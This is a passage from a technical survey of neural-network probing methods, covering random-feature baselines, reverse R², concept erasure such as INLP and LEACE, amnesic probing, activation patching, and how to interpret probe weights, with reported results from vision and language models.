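The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. The loss can be low because the representation contains a lot of information or because the probe has learned to use it well. These are separate explanations, but that does not refute the advice to use the most accurate probe, since making the last term as small as possible gives the best estimate of I(T;R).

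Zhu and Rudzicz also argue that the control task and the reduced-activation comparison are nearly equivalent, because the two criteria's errors have the same mathematical form. They ranked more than 10,000 probe settings by both criteria and report that the results "highly agree", but the rank correlations were only 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish. They defend their conclusion by saying that the accuracy and cross-entropy versions of a single criterion correlated about as weakly. Still, with correlations this low, the two criteria would often select different probes.

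A powerful probe is better for finding out whether information is present in a layer at all, while a linear probe is better for finding out what the layer has made easier to read, in the sense of Xu and colleagues' usable information.

Another argument for linear probes comes from how transformers work. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) point out that a transformer's output layer and parts of its attention modules read the residual stream through linear maps. When they trained a small transformer on division modulo 97 but gave it a nonlinear output network, it reached about 95 percent accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20 percent. In some other runs, the model arranged the numbers in a circle and the linear probe succeeded.

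This supports matching the probe to how the network uses its own layers' outputs. But the theorem covers only features that a linear map can decode, so it does not show that a transformer must represent everything linearly.

### Why random features can predict almost any smooth property

Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, explain why an untrained network can do so well. Let z(x) be a numerical property of a picture x, such as the position of an object, and let ψ_ω(x) be the output of a unit with random weights ω. If z is smooth enough, we can write it as an average over all possible random units, each multiplied by a suitable coefficient β(ω). A layer of d random units is a sample from that population, which gives the estimate

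ẑ(x) = (1/d) · Σ β(ω_i)·ψ_ωi(x)

This is a weighted sum of activations, so a linear probe can compute it. The expected squared error is at most K²R²/d, where d is the number of units, K is the largest output a unit can have, and R measures how complicated the property is for this type of unit. Doubling the number of units halves this bound.

The result guarantees that a good linear probe exists, but a researcher with limited training data may not find it. Experiments are also needed to determine whether the several hundred or few thousand units in a typical layer are enough.

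### Predicting the activations from the property

Kutluozen and colleagues also test whether a decodable property is dominant, as the kernel PCA method does. They reverse the probe and use linear regression to predict the activations from the properties. They score predictions in both directions by R², the share of the variance a prediction explains. For the activations f(x), this is

R²_rev = 1 − E‖f(x) − f̂(z)‖² / E‖f(x) − E[f]‖²

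where f̂(z) is the prediction and E is the average over pictures. Suppose two units in a layer equal two independent properties, and another 98 units have the same variance but are unrelated to them. A probe can recover both properties perfectly, but reverse R² is only 0.02. In the XOR hidden layer, the label explains only 9 percent of the variance, and adding the unit h3 lowers this to 0.0025 percent.

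A set of r independent properties can explain at most as much variance as the r leading principal components. Kutluozen and colleagues treat that amount as a ceiling and report how much of it the properties explain. This makes it fairer to compare networks whose variance is spread over different numbers of directions.

Their spectral test takes the r leading components, rescales them to equal variance, and measures how much of each component the properties explain, on average. A score of 1 means the leading components are linear functions of the properties. A third test covers new kinds of input by applying a probe to pictures in another style.

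They first tried the tests on simulated data with two known coordinates, which they passed through 256 random cosine waves and then a small ReLU network. They left some copies of the network with random weights and trained others to output the coordinates, with or without a penalty on large weights. The table gives the results for layers of 1,024 units.

| Network | Ordinary probe, R² | Reverse R² |
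|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 1.00 | about 0.2 |
| Trained, no penalty | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Trained, with penalty | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The ordinary probe's accuracy does not distinguish the three networks. About 100 random units were enough for a nearly perfect score. Kutluozen and colleagues think the penalty made a difference because reading a coordinate from a low-variance direction requires large output weights. Penalizing those weights pushes the coordinates into the dominant directions.

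The spectral test distinguished trained networks from random ones less clearly when the networks were wide. The random network's score rose from 0.16 with four units to 0.71 with 1,024, while the scores of both trained networks stayed close to 1.

### Results on pretrained vision models

The main experiment used computer-drawn scenes of four people and two animals, with 10,000 scenes in each of two visual styles. The probes had to predict the 12 coordinates that set their positions. DINOv3 is a family of vision models trained without labels, DeiT learned to classify pictures, and CLIP learned to match pictures with captions. Each cell gives the trained model's result first and an untrained copy's second.

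| Model | Ordinary probe, R² | Reverse R² | Share of ceiling | Spectral test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, small | 0.86 / 0.45 | 0.26 / 0.02 | 0.38 / 0.04 | 0.27 / 0.03 |
| DINOv3, base | 0.91 / 0.66 | 0.19 / 0.02 | 0.31 / 0.04 | 0.26 / 0.03 |
| DINOv3, large | 0.91 / 0.74 | 0.17 / 0.02 | 0.26 / 0.05 | 0.24 / 0.02 |
| DeiT, base | 0.89 / 0.55 | 0.19 / 0.02 | 0.27 / 0.04 | 0.23 / 0.02 |
| CLIP, base | 0.87 / 0.45 | 0.17 / 0.02 | 0.27 / 0.04 | 0.21 / 0.02 |

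Training made the positions easier to decode and increased their share of the variance, but that share was still at most 38 percent of the maximum possible in these models. The larger DINOv3 models predicted the positions at least as well as the small one, even though the positions accounted for less of their variance. A property that is easier to decode therefore doesn't necessarily account for more of the variance.

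An untrained baseline can easily mislead if the probe's penalty isn't tuned. With one fixed penalty for both networks, the probe's R² was 0.33 on the untrained base model and 0.88 on the trained one. The untrained activations had 14 to 29 times less variance, so the same penalty restricted their probe much more. Tuning the penalty raised the scores to 0.66 and 0.91, which means that more than half of the apparent benefit of training had come from the penalty. The probe on the untrained network was still worse at locating the animals, which are small in the pictures.

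With ResNet-50, the ordinary probe did slightly better on the untrained network (0.95) than on the trained one (0.93). Kutluozen and colleagues left this model out of their overall counts because they had not adjusted the untrained copy's normalization statistics to the pictures.

Reverse R² also needs a baseline. On 3D Shapes, a collection of pictures of single objects against plain backgrounds, reverse R² was 0.67 for an untrained DINOv3 model and only 0.11 for the trained one, although an ordinary probe scored 0.96 on both. Simple properties such as color account for most of the differences between these pictures, and reverse R² was 0.84 even for the raw pixels. A network that changes its input very little can therefore score highly without learning anything. The comparison also depends on how the properties are written as numbers, since the trained model scored slightly higher than the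 untrained one when the researchers used a different encoding.

Results on photographs were similar to those on the drawn scenes. On 20,000 pictures of celebrities with 40 labeled attributes, the trained DINOv3 and CLIP models reached 28 to 36 percent of the ceiling, while untrained versions reached 7 to 11 percent.

Low scores on these tests rule out that the chosen properties dominate the layer, but not that the network uses them.

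### Which baselines to report

Barez and colleagues recommend reporting control tasks and probes on random representations, using the simplest adequate probe, and repeating the analysis with different seeds and data splits. In practice, a probe score on held-out data is much easier to interpret next to these figures:

- **The most common label.** If 95 percent of the examples are negative, always answering "negative" is 95 percent accurate.
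- **The input.** The same probe on the pixels or word embeddings shows how much the later layers add.
- **Untrained copies.** Use several random initializations, and tune the penalty separately for each network.
- **A control task.** This matters most if the same words or objects occur in both the training and test data. Keep each one's random label fixed.
- **Probe complexity.** If a nonlinear probe does better than a linear one, report both scores, along with selectivity or description length.
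- **Reverse R² and its ceiling.** Include these for trained and untrained networks if the claim is that a property is dominant.

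## Does the network use the information a probe reads?

A network can carry information that it doesn't use to produce its output. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, so irrelevant information can remain in the activations if it doesn't raise the loss. To find out whether a network uses a property, researchers change how the activations represent it and check whether the output changes.

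### Properties the task does not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks on data where a given property could not help with the task, then probed for that property. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Some networks trained only on the 69,652 training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help them choose an answer. Others trained on the same number of pairs with mixed tenses. The researchers repeated the experiment for whether the subject was singular or plural, and again for the object.

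The table gives probe accuracy in percent for one of their recurrent networks. Guessing would score 50.

| Property | Pretrained embeddings, property varies | Pretrained embeddings, property constant | Random embeddings, property varies | Random embeddings, property constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 | 63.8 | 63.1 |
| Number of the subject | 79.5 | 78.8 | 68.5 | 69.1 |
| Number of the object | 76.1 | 75.5 | 63.9 | 63.8 |

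The probes did about equally well whether or not the property could help with the task. Their accuracy fell sharply when the networks started with random word embeddings, so much of it came from embeddings pretrained on other text. These probes had a hidden layer of 200 units, so their scores don't show how much a linear probe could have read.

In a second experiment, the networks had to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. The researchers inserted the letter c at random into half the strings. Its presence had nothing to do with the answer, yet a probe could detect it well above chance. Networks with smaller representations kept less of this information.

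A high probe score therefore doesn't mean that the task requires the property. But these experiments don't show that the trained networks ignored tense, because nobody tested whether altering the tense information inside them would change their answers.

### Removing the probe's direction

The simplest intervention removes the direction that the probe reads. This is a form of erasure, which means editing activations so that they no longer reveal a property. If w is the probe's weight vector, scaled to length 1, the edit replaces each activation vector h with

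h′ = h − (w·h)·w

For w = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (5, 0), w·h is 3. The edit subtracts 3·(0.6, 0.8) = (1.8, 2.4) and leaves h′ = (3.2, −2.4). The probe's weighted sum becomes 0.6·3.2 − 0.8·2.4 = 0. The edit makes this sum zero for every input, so this probe can no longer tell the classes apart. The network then runs its remaining layers on h′, and the researcher measures how much the output changes.

Erasing what a probe reads disables the probe, but the layer may still hold the property. *Refit the Probe* gives the example of a layer that holds a label y twice, h = (y, y), and a probe that reads only the first copy. The edit leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read the label perfectly from the second unit. The network's accuracy collapses if it reads the first copy, even though the layer still holds the label, but doesn't change if it reads the second, even though the network depends on the label.

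The same thing happened in small networks trained to track something as they read a sequence, such as how deeply a bracket is nested. On the bracket task, removing one direction from the activations lowered the networks' accuracy by close to a third, yet new probes trained on the edited activations were as accurate as the old ones. Across all tasks, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original probe's in 58 of 60 runs.

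A linear probe can still detect a property after we remove an earlier probe's direction, even if the layer holds no exact copies of the property. In the earlier example, the class means differ by 1 on each of two units, one much noisier than the other, and the best linear probe has an AUROC of 0.77. After we remove that probe's direction, the class means are still 0.88 apart, and a new probe reaches an AUROC of 0.58.

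### Removing everything a linear probe can read

One remedy is to repeat the edit. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, called this iterative nullspace projection (INLP):

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property.
2. Remove every direction the classifier reads. What remains is the classifier's nullspace, the set of directions that have no effect on its scores.
3. Train a new classifier on the edited activations and remove its directions too.
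4. Stop when a new classifier does no better than always choosing the most common label.

INLP was used on word embeddings to remove the difference between words associated with men and words associated with women. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy had fallen from 100 percent to 49.3 percent. A classifier with one hidden layer still reached 85.0 percent, because INLP removes only what a linear classifier can read.

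*LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, replaces the repeated training with a formula. It relies on the theorem that no linear predictor can beat a constant one, under any convex loss, if and only if all classes have the same mean activations. Equal means are sufficient because, with a convex loss, a linear predictor's average loss on a class is at least its loss at the class mean. If all the class means are the same point, the predictor cannot do better than using its output at that point for every example.

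Many edits can make the class means equal. LEACE picks the one that changes the activations least on average, measured by squared distance:

r(h) = h − W⁺·P·W·(h − μ)

Here μ is the overall mean, and W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions. P keeps only the directions in which the rescaled class means differ, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. With k classes, the edit removes at most k − 1 dimensions, so for two classes it removes only one.

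In the two-unit example, one projection is enough if it removes the difference of means, the direction (1, 1)/√2, instead of the best probe's direction. The class means then coincide, so a new linear probe can't learn to tell the classes apart. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared this kind of single projection with 35 rounds of INLP on word embeddings. The single projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well and disturbed the other relations between words less.

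The guarantee doesn't cover nonlinear classifiers, and the later layers of a network are nonlinear. It also applies only to the data as a whole. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that gender could be unreadable across all professions but still readable among nurses. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) therefore distinguishes erasing a property overall from erasing it within each class of the main task.

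*Erasing the Wrong Thing* also notes that a linear score can still be useful for ranking examples when the class means are equal. Suppose a unit is always 0 for one class, while for the other it is −1 two thirds of the time and 2 one third of the time. Both means are 0, so a logistic regression learns nothing, but a threshold at −0.5 classifies five sixths of the examples correctly if the classes are equally common.

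### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used INLP to test whether a language model needs the properties that probes find in it. They erased a grammatical property from BERT's last hidden layer, passed the edited activations to the output layer and measured how often the model still predicted the correct word.

Removing many directions can lower accuracy whatever they contain, so the researchers also removed the same number of random directions as a control. The table gives accuracies in percent. BERT started at 94 percent because it could see the word it had to predict in this version of the test.

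| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Words, no edit | Words, random directions removed | Words, property erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0 | 94.1 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 585 | 89.5 | 94.1 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 264 | 92.3 | 94.1 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Type of name | 133 | 93.5 | 94.0 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.0 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
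| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 94.0 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

The clearest evidence of use is for part of speech, sorted into 12 types. Erasing this information lowered BERT's accuracy by 32 points, while erasing random directions lowered it by 4. A probe could also find the start of a phrase with 85 percent accuracy, but erasing that information did not lower BERT's accuracy. BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers but not in the last.

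Elazar and colleagues also conclude, on weak evidence, that grammatical relations are important. INLP removed 738 of the layer's 768 dimensions, and removing that many random directions was almost as harmful. When the researchers hid the word to be predicted, as in BERT's training, accuracy was 4.67 percent after either removal.

A second control tested whether the edit had removed more than the intended property. The researchers gave the correct labels back to the model as extra inputs and retrained the output layer. Accuracy returned to 97.3 percent for the 12 parts of speech but only to 73.8 percent for grammatical relations, so in that case INLP had also removed other useful information. Retraining with the extra inputs also raised the unedited model's accuracy by 3 to 4 points, so these figures slightly overstate the recovery.

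The kinds of mistakes are better evidence than the drop in accuracy, because they show whether the output changed as we would expect from erasing the property. With the words hidden and the part of speech erased, accuracy on conjunctions fell from 78 to 4 percent, but on nouns only from 43 to 34 percent. BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" and "a" with "final" in some sentences. It predicted a noun or verb for 3,982 of 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, up from 200 before the erasure. We would expect mistakes like these from a model that lacks information about the part of speech.

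Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from erasure. This is weak evidence of how the two are related in general, because there were so few properties and the number of directions removed varied from 22 to 738. Phrase boundaries are a clearer example of information that a probe can read but the network may not use, since erasing them did no damage.

### Choosing a different eraser

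The choice of erasure method can change the conclusion. *LEACE* repeated the part-of-speech test on BERT with 18 types, editing one layer at a time. LEACE removed 17 dimensions. INLP removed 360 over 20 rounds, and a classifier could still do better than always choosing the most common type. INLP did the most damage at layer 6, while LEACE did little damage before layer 8 and the most at layer 11. The earlier peak may therefore have come from other information that INLP removed.

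Later layers can also rebuild an erased property from what remains. After Elazar and colleagues erased the part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers could recover most of it if no words in the input were masked. To prevent this, *LEACE* erased the part of speech at the input to every block, fitting each eraser to activations that the earlier erasers had already edited. The table gives the prediction loss in bits per byte of text (lower is better). SAL is an older eraser, and the last column is the loss of a model that predicts using only how common each token is.

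| Model | No edit | Random directions removed | LEACE | SAL | Token frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Removing random directions had almost no effect, so the models depend on the directions that carry the part of speech. But after erasure with LEACE, Pythia 12B predicted text worse than a model that uses only token frequencies. A model that had lost only the part of speech should still have been able to use those frequencies. The edits must also have disrupted the rest of its computation, so the increase in loss overstates how much the model relies on the part of speech.

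### Copying activations from another run

Activation patching replaces information instead of removing it. The researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies some activations from the first run into the same layer of the second, and lets the second run continue. If the second run's output moves toward the first run's output, the copied activations carried information the network uses.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared patching with linear probes in a vision transformer that counts objects. A vision transformer cuts a picture into square patches and processes one token for each. An extra token, called CLS, collects information from the whole picture, and the network takes its answer from that token. The pictures contained one to ten black squares and rectangles, and the network counted them without error.

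In the basic experiment, one picture showed objects A and B and the other showed only A. Copying the tokens where B appeared from the first picture to the second should make the network count two objects. Copying A's tokens should make no difference if they describe only A, because A is in both pictures.

| Layers | Probe for the count, object tokens | Effect of copying object tokens | Probe for the count, CLS token | Effect of copying the CLS token |
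|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Poor | Copying B changes 1 to 2 | Poor | None |
| Middle | Improving but inaccurate | Copying A changes 1 to 2 | Over 90% | None |
| Final | Over 90% | None | High | Changes 1 to 2 |

In the middle layers, object A's tokens carried information about the rest of the picture that changed the answer when the tokens were copied, even though a probe could not read the count accurately from them. In the final layers, a probe could read the count from the object tokens, but copying them had no effect.

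The network's design partly explains this. After the last block, the network computes its answer from the CLS token alone, so editing the object tokens there cannot change the answer. In the blocks just before, the CLS token could still take in information from the object tokens, so the lack of an effect there is better evidence of what the network learned.

Huang and Chang suggest that attention moves information about the count from the object tokens to the CLS token in the middle layers. Later blocks would then overwrite a copied CLS value with information from the unedited object tokens, which would also explain why copying the CLS token in those layers has no effect. They describe this account as preliminary.

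The probes did poorly in the middle layers, but more training pictures might have improved their scores on new ones. Huang and Chang had 750 training pictures and 768 activations per token, so a linear probe could probably fit almost any labels. Still, further patching experiments support the idea that these tokens carry only a rough count. In one, the researchers copied a rectangle's tokens from a picture with three objects into a picture with only the rectangle. The answer rose from 1 to 2 but never reached 3. They found the same general pattern in 20 pairs of pictures.

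### Objections to the edits themselves

An intervention can mislead by changing too much or too little. It is complete if it fully changes the property it targets, and selective if it leaves other properties alone. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) measured both qualities in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, using separate probes trained on different data from the probes that guided the interventions.

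If an edit is meant to change a singular subject to a plural one, and the separate probe then gives "plural" a probability of 0.8, the edit's completeness is 0.8. If the edit is meant to remove the information instead, the probe should give both options a probability of 0.5, so the same result has a completeness of 0.4. Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, so an edit that does nothing has a reliability of zero even though it is perfectly selective.

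Researchers tested six methods of editing a property in BERT's hidden layers, using sentences such as "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door", where the verb must agree with "boy" and not with "keys". Every method involved a tradeoff between completeness (fully changing the target property) and selectivity (leaving other properties unchanged), and none was reliable at every layer. Methods that replaced one value of the property with another were more reliable than methods that removed the property, such as INLP. Nonlinear edits worked better in early and middle layers, and linear edits worked better in later ones.

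This test uses probes to check interventions that were meant to go beyond probes. An edit could change the separate probe's output without changing the information the network uses. Canby and colleagues found that more reliable edits also had larger effects on BERT's predictions, which suggests that their measure captures something the network uses. However, they studied only one model and two properties, each with two possible values.

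Another objection is that an edit can produce activations that never occur on real inputs. English subjects are singular or plural, so a network may never have had to process a subject that an edit has made neither. Patching copies activations from real inputs, but the combination can still be new, for example when one token's activations come from a picture with two objects and the rest come from a picture with one.

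Copying only part of a vector is riskier than copying all of it. *Refit the Probe* describes work from 2024 by Makelov and colleagues, who showed that such an edit can act through a normally dormant pathway. For example, suppose a layer has two units. A property sets the first to 1 or −1, but the output depends only on the second, which is 0 for every real input, so the network doesn't use the property. Let a = (1, 0) and b = (−1, 0). Replacing b's value along the direction (1, 1)/√2 with a's value gives (0, 1). The second unit is now 1, so the output changes as if the network used the property. Copying the whole vector gives (1, 0) and leaves the output unchanged.

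Interventions can also miss a property that the network does use, and one cause is the scale of the activations. After fitting a probe to standardized units, a researcher has to convert its direction back to the original scale, and the converted direction may point mainly along units that barely vary. Removing it then changes little, even if the network uses the property. This happened in *Refit the Probe* with a pretrained network that tracked whether it had seen an odd number of ones. Removing one direction reduced the network's accuracy by 0.02 percent, but removing all the directions INLP found destroyed nearly all of its accuracy.

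The other cause is that the network holds redundant copies of the information. In the two pretrained models in that study, removing all the INLP directions eliminated 71 and 89 percent of the accuracy, while removing random sets of the same size eliminated less than 3 percent. Anyone who had removed only one direction could have concluded that the models didn't use the information.

A network may also store copies of the same information in different layers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, 2026) removed a direction from Emu3, a model trained on text and images. Removing it from early layers reduced accuracy on much the same tasks as removing it from late layers (the two sets of drops had a correlation of 0.97). They suggest that the model stores the same spatial information in both sets of layers.

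### When probes and interventions agree

The direction a probe reads sometimes affects the output. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) studied a direction that distinguishes true from false statements in a language model. Removing this direction changed the model's answer for 18.1 percent of statements. The study also used a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each activation vector with a few features, in this case drawn from a set of 16,384. Removing 16 features that were both close to the probe's direction and influential on the output changed 12.1 percent of answers, while removing random features changed 0.7 percent.

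*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* tested edits that replace one value with another. For "Paris is part of", the researchers subtracted the direction for France, added the one for Germany and checked whether the model now preferred "Germany". In Llama 3.1 8B, the directions identified the correct broader concept for 75 percent of items. The edits succeeded in 56 percent of cases, compared with 0.14 percent for random edits of the same size.

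Some edits also changed related answers in the way we would expect. After the researchers changed the country of Tiberias from Israel to Morocco, the model also ranked Northern Africa above Western Asia and Africa above Asia, although they had not edited those relations directly. This is stronger evidence that the model uses the edited information than a change in one answer would be, because random damage would be unlikely to produce consistent answers for country, region and continent.

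Edits did not always succeed where decoding was accurate. For plants and animals in Qwen3 14B, decoding was 80 percent accurate, but edits succeeded only 12 percent of the time. In Llama 3.1 8B, directions learned in one subject area often identified the correct concept in another, but edits using them in the second area succeeded much less often.

A successful edit also doesn't show that the network depends on that direction alone. In *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), adding a direction reliably changed the language several models wrote in. Removing the same direction sometimes had a strong effect but never fully erased the language from the activations, so these models probably also represent language in other ways.

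Zhang and colleagues tested models trained on text and images. They took the difference between the average activations for text and for images, then removed that direction while the models worked on text alone. In Chameleon-7B, accuracy fell by 27.6 points on a task about following directions but rose by 5.6 on a logic task. Removing any of 101 random directions had no comparable effect. A probe on the text-image direction was most accurate at the layer where removing that direction did the most damage.

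BAGEL, a model that both interprets and generates images, has a separate pathway for each task. In the pathway for interpreting images, a probe on the corresponding direction was 73 percent accurate, but removing the direction lowered accuracy on spatial tasks no more than on logic tasks. Removing 16 directions reduced accuracy by 19.7 points on spatial tasks and 32.3 on logic tasks. BAGEL may still use the spatial information in that pathway, but these edits could not separate it from information the model needs for other tasks.

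## Do a probe's weights show which units or directions matter?

A linear probe multiplies each unit's activation by a weight, which determines how much the probe's score changes if that activation changes and all the others stay the same. The largest weights don't necessarily belong to the most important units, because a unit that carries no information about the property can have a larger weight than one that does.

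### Weights that cancel noise

Neuroscientists ran into this problem when they trained linear classifiers on brain recordings. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explain it with two sensors. Let s be the signal of interest and d a disturbance, such as the heartbeat:

x1 = s + d

x2 = d

The best linear readout is x1 − x2, which equals s. Its weights are 1 and −1, so x2 looks as important as x1, even though x2 records only the heartbeat. The readout needs x2 to subtract the heartbeat from x1. Statisticians call such a variable a suppressor. Suppressors also mislead common methods for explaining nonlinear models, according to *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025).

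A sensor without any signal can even get the larger weight. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, the class means differ by 3 on x1 and not at all on x2, so x2 alone doesn't help predict the class. But when noise pushes x1 up, x2 tends to be low, so adding 2·x2 to x1 cancels much of the noise. This reduces the variance within each class from 1.02 to 0.42 while the class means stay 3 apart, and it raises the correlation with the class label from 0.83 to 0.92. The best linear classifier therefore gives x2 twice the weight of x1.

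### Turning weights into a pattern

Haufe and colleagues recommend looking at how each unit varies with the probe's score. For a probe with a single score ŝ = w·x, they define the pattern as

a = Σ_x·w / Var(ŝ)

where Σ_x is the covariance matrix of the activations. Each entry of a is the covariance between one unit and the score, divided by the score's variance. Suppose the signal and the heartbeat are uncorrelated and have variances S and D. For the weights (1, −1), we get

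Σ_x·w = (S + D − D, D − D) = (S, 0)

The score's variance is S, so the pattern is (1, 0), which correctly shows that only x1 contains the signal. In the other example, the weights (1, 2) also give a pattern proportional to (1, 0).

Weights and patterns point in the same direction if all units are uncorrelated and vary equally. Brain recordings rarely meet this condition, and units in a hidden layer are usually correlated too.

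Haufe and colleagues compared weights and patterns on 100 artificial datasets with 64 sensors each. The signal made up 10 percent of the data, a disturbance 60 percent and random noise the remaining 30 percent. The table shows how well each measure matched the true pattern of the signal. An L1 penalty, which is proportional to the absolute size of the weights, sets many of them to exactly zero.

| Measure | Correlation with the true pattern |
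|---|---|
| Logistic regression weights, no penalty | 0.44 |
| Logistic regression weights, L1 penalty | 0.65 |
| Logistic regression weights, L2 penalty | 0.76 |
| Correlation of each sensor with the label | 0.87 |
| Patterns computed from any of these weights | 0.96–0.99 |
| Covariance of each sensor with the label | 0.96–0.99 |

The penalties helped, but even the penalized classifiers put large weights on sensors that recorded only the disturbance. The weights also varied much more between datasets than the patterns did. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) describes the same instability in classifiers that researchers use to find concepts in hidden layers. These classifiers' weights depend on the penalty and the random seed, particularly when there is little data.

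For a probe fitted by unpenalized least squares, the pattern is proportional to the covariance of each unit with the target. With two classes, it is proportional to the difference of class means. Sadeghi and Becker derive the same result for the Fisher discriminant. The difference of means therefore shows where in the layer the classes differ, as well as being a quick substitute for a trained probe.

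If the score used to compute a pattern still contains noise, units that carry the noise will appear in the pattern. Patterns also can't separate properties that occur together. If most cats in a set of photographs are indoors, the pattern of a cat probe will include units that respond to rooms.

A pattern also doesn't show which units the network uses. A later layer could compute x1 − x2, as the probe does, and editing x2 would then change the output even though x2's entry in the pattern is zero.

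### Probes that read only a few units

Another approach is to limit how many units a probe can read. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained probes on at most k units, with k as low as 1. They tested more than 100 properties in seven language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

They probed the inner activations of the feedforward modules, where a nonlinear function acts on each unit separately. This makes single units more likely to mean something on their own. There is no such reason to expect this in the residual stream.

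Trying every possible set of units quickly becomes impractical, since 4,096 units give more than 11 billion sets of three. Researchers therefore often rank units by the difference between their class means and keep the top k, as *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) does on 113 tasks. In the heartbeat example, this ranking would select x1 and leave out x2, whereas ranking by the size of a full probe's weights would rank them equally. Gurnee and colleagues first used differences of means to reduce the number of candidate units. They then either computed the best small set or repeatedly retrained the probe and dropped the units with the smallest weights.

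Some single neurons matched a property closely, such as one that responded almost only to French text. Setting a French-text neuron to zero raised the average loss on French text by 8 percent in the smallest model but by only 0.2 percent in the largest, and it hardly affected other text. This suggests that the models use these neurons.

Other units responded to much more than the property being probed. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons that responded to the phrase "social security", but each also responded to many unrelated phrases. Only their sum separated "social security" from nearly everything else. Another neuron seemed to detect the titles of scientific papers almost perfectly, but titles accounted for less than half of its activity. Most of the rest came from section headings, which were too rare in the probe's data to affect the score much.

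A sparse probe can also leave out units that matter. If two units carry the same information, the probe needs only one of them. Wang and colleagues found that about ten units, selected from all layers of a language model, were enough to distinguish grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones fairly well. But probes on the same number of randomly chosen units also had some success, so the information was not confined to the selected units.

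### Why a direction that barely varies can get a large weight

A probe's weight vector can also point in a misleading direction. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, derive the weight that a regression probe gives to each principal direction of a layer, meaning each direction found by ordinary PCA. Let z_j be the value of example j along one of these directions and f_j its target, with the means subtracted from both. Values along different principal directions are uncorrelated, so we can find each weight separately by minimizing

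Σ (w·z_j − f_j)² + λ·w²

where λ is the strength of the L2 penalty. Setting the derivative to zero gives

w·(Σ z_j² + λ) = Σ z_j·f_j

Dividing by the number of examples n turns the sums into a variance and a covariance:

w = covariance / (variance + λ/n)

With λ = 0 this is ordinary least squares, and with a positive λ it is ridge regression.

Even a direction unrelated to the target will have some covariance with it by chance. The typical size of this covariance is σ_v·σ_f/√n, where σ_v and σ_f are the standard deviations of the direction and the target. Without a penalty, the direction's weight is the covariance divided by the variance σ_v², so its typical size is σ_f/(σ_v·√n), which is larger for directions that vary less.

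The table shows a case with 8,000 examples and a target with a standard deviation of 1. The related direction has a correlation of 0.5 with the target.

| | Related direction | Unrelated direction |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 2 | 0.01 |
| Covariance with the target | 1 | 0.00011 |
| Weight with λ = 0 | 0.25 | 1.12 |
| Weight with λ = 80 | 0.25 | 0.011 |
| Weight with λ = 0, times standard deviation | 0.5 | 0.011 |

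Without a penalty, the unrelated direction gets more than four times the weight of the related one. That direction still has little effect on the score because it barely varies, as the last row shows. A probe can therefore predict well even if its weight vector points mostly in an unrelated direction. A penalty of 80 cuts the weight on the unrelated direction to about a hundredth and leaves the other weight almost unchanged.

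As λ grows very large, the weights become proportional to the covariances, which are the pattern for least squares. Ridge regression is thus a compromise between the best readout and the pattern. But the signal can also lie in a direction with little variance. If the heartbeat is much stronger than the signal, nearly all the variance of the two sensors lies along (1, 1), while the clean signal lies along (1, −1), so a strong penalty would leave much of the heartbeat in the score.

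### Testing the probe's direction on birth years

Emneby and colleagues tested their theory on Llama-2-7B, a language model with 4,096 units in its residual stream. They used 8,000 prompts about people born between 1900 and 1999, each ending in "was born in 19", so that the next digit gave the decade. The probes predicted the birth year from the layer 8 activations at the last token of the name.

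To test a direction, the researchers replaced one person's value along it with another person's. They then measured the squared error between the model's new prediction and the other person's decade. For comparison, they used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction to make such swaps succeed.

| Direction | Probe loss | Intervention loss | Variance along the direction | Angle to the DAS direction |
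|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe without penalty | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.02 | 85° |
| Ridge probe (λ = 10,000) | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26° |
| DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

The probe without a penalty had the lowest loss on its training data, but swapping values along its direction gave an intervention loss of 13.7, the same as with no intervention. The ridge probe's direction worked nearly as well as the DAS direction, even though the researchers had used interventions only to choose the penalty.

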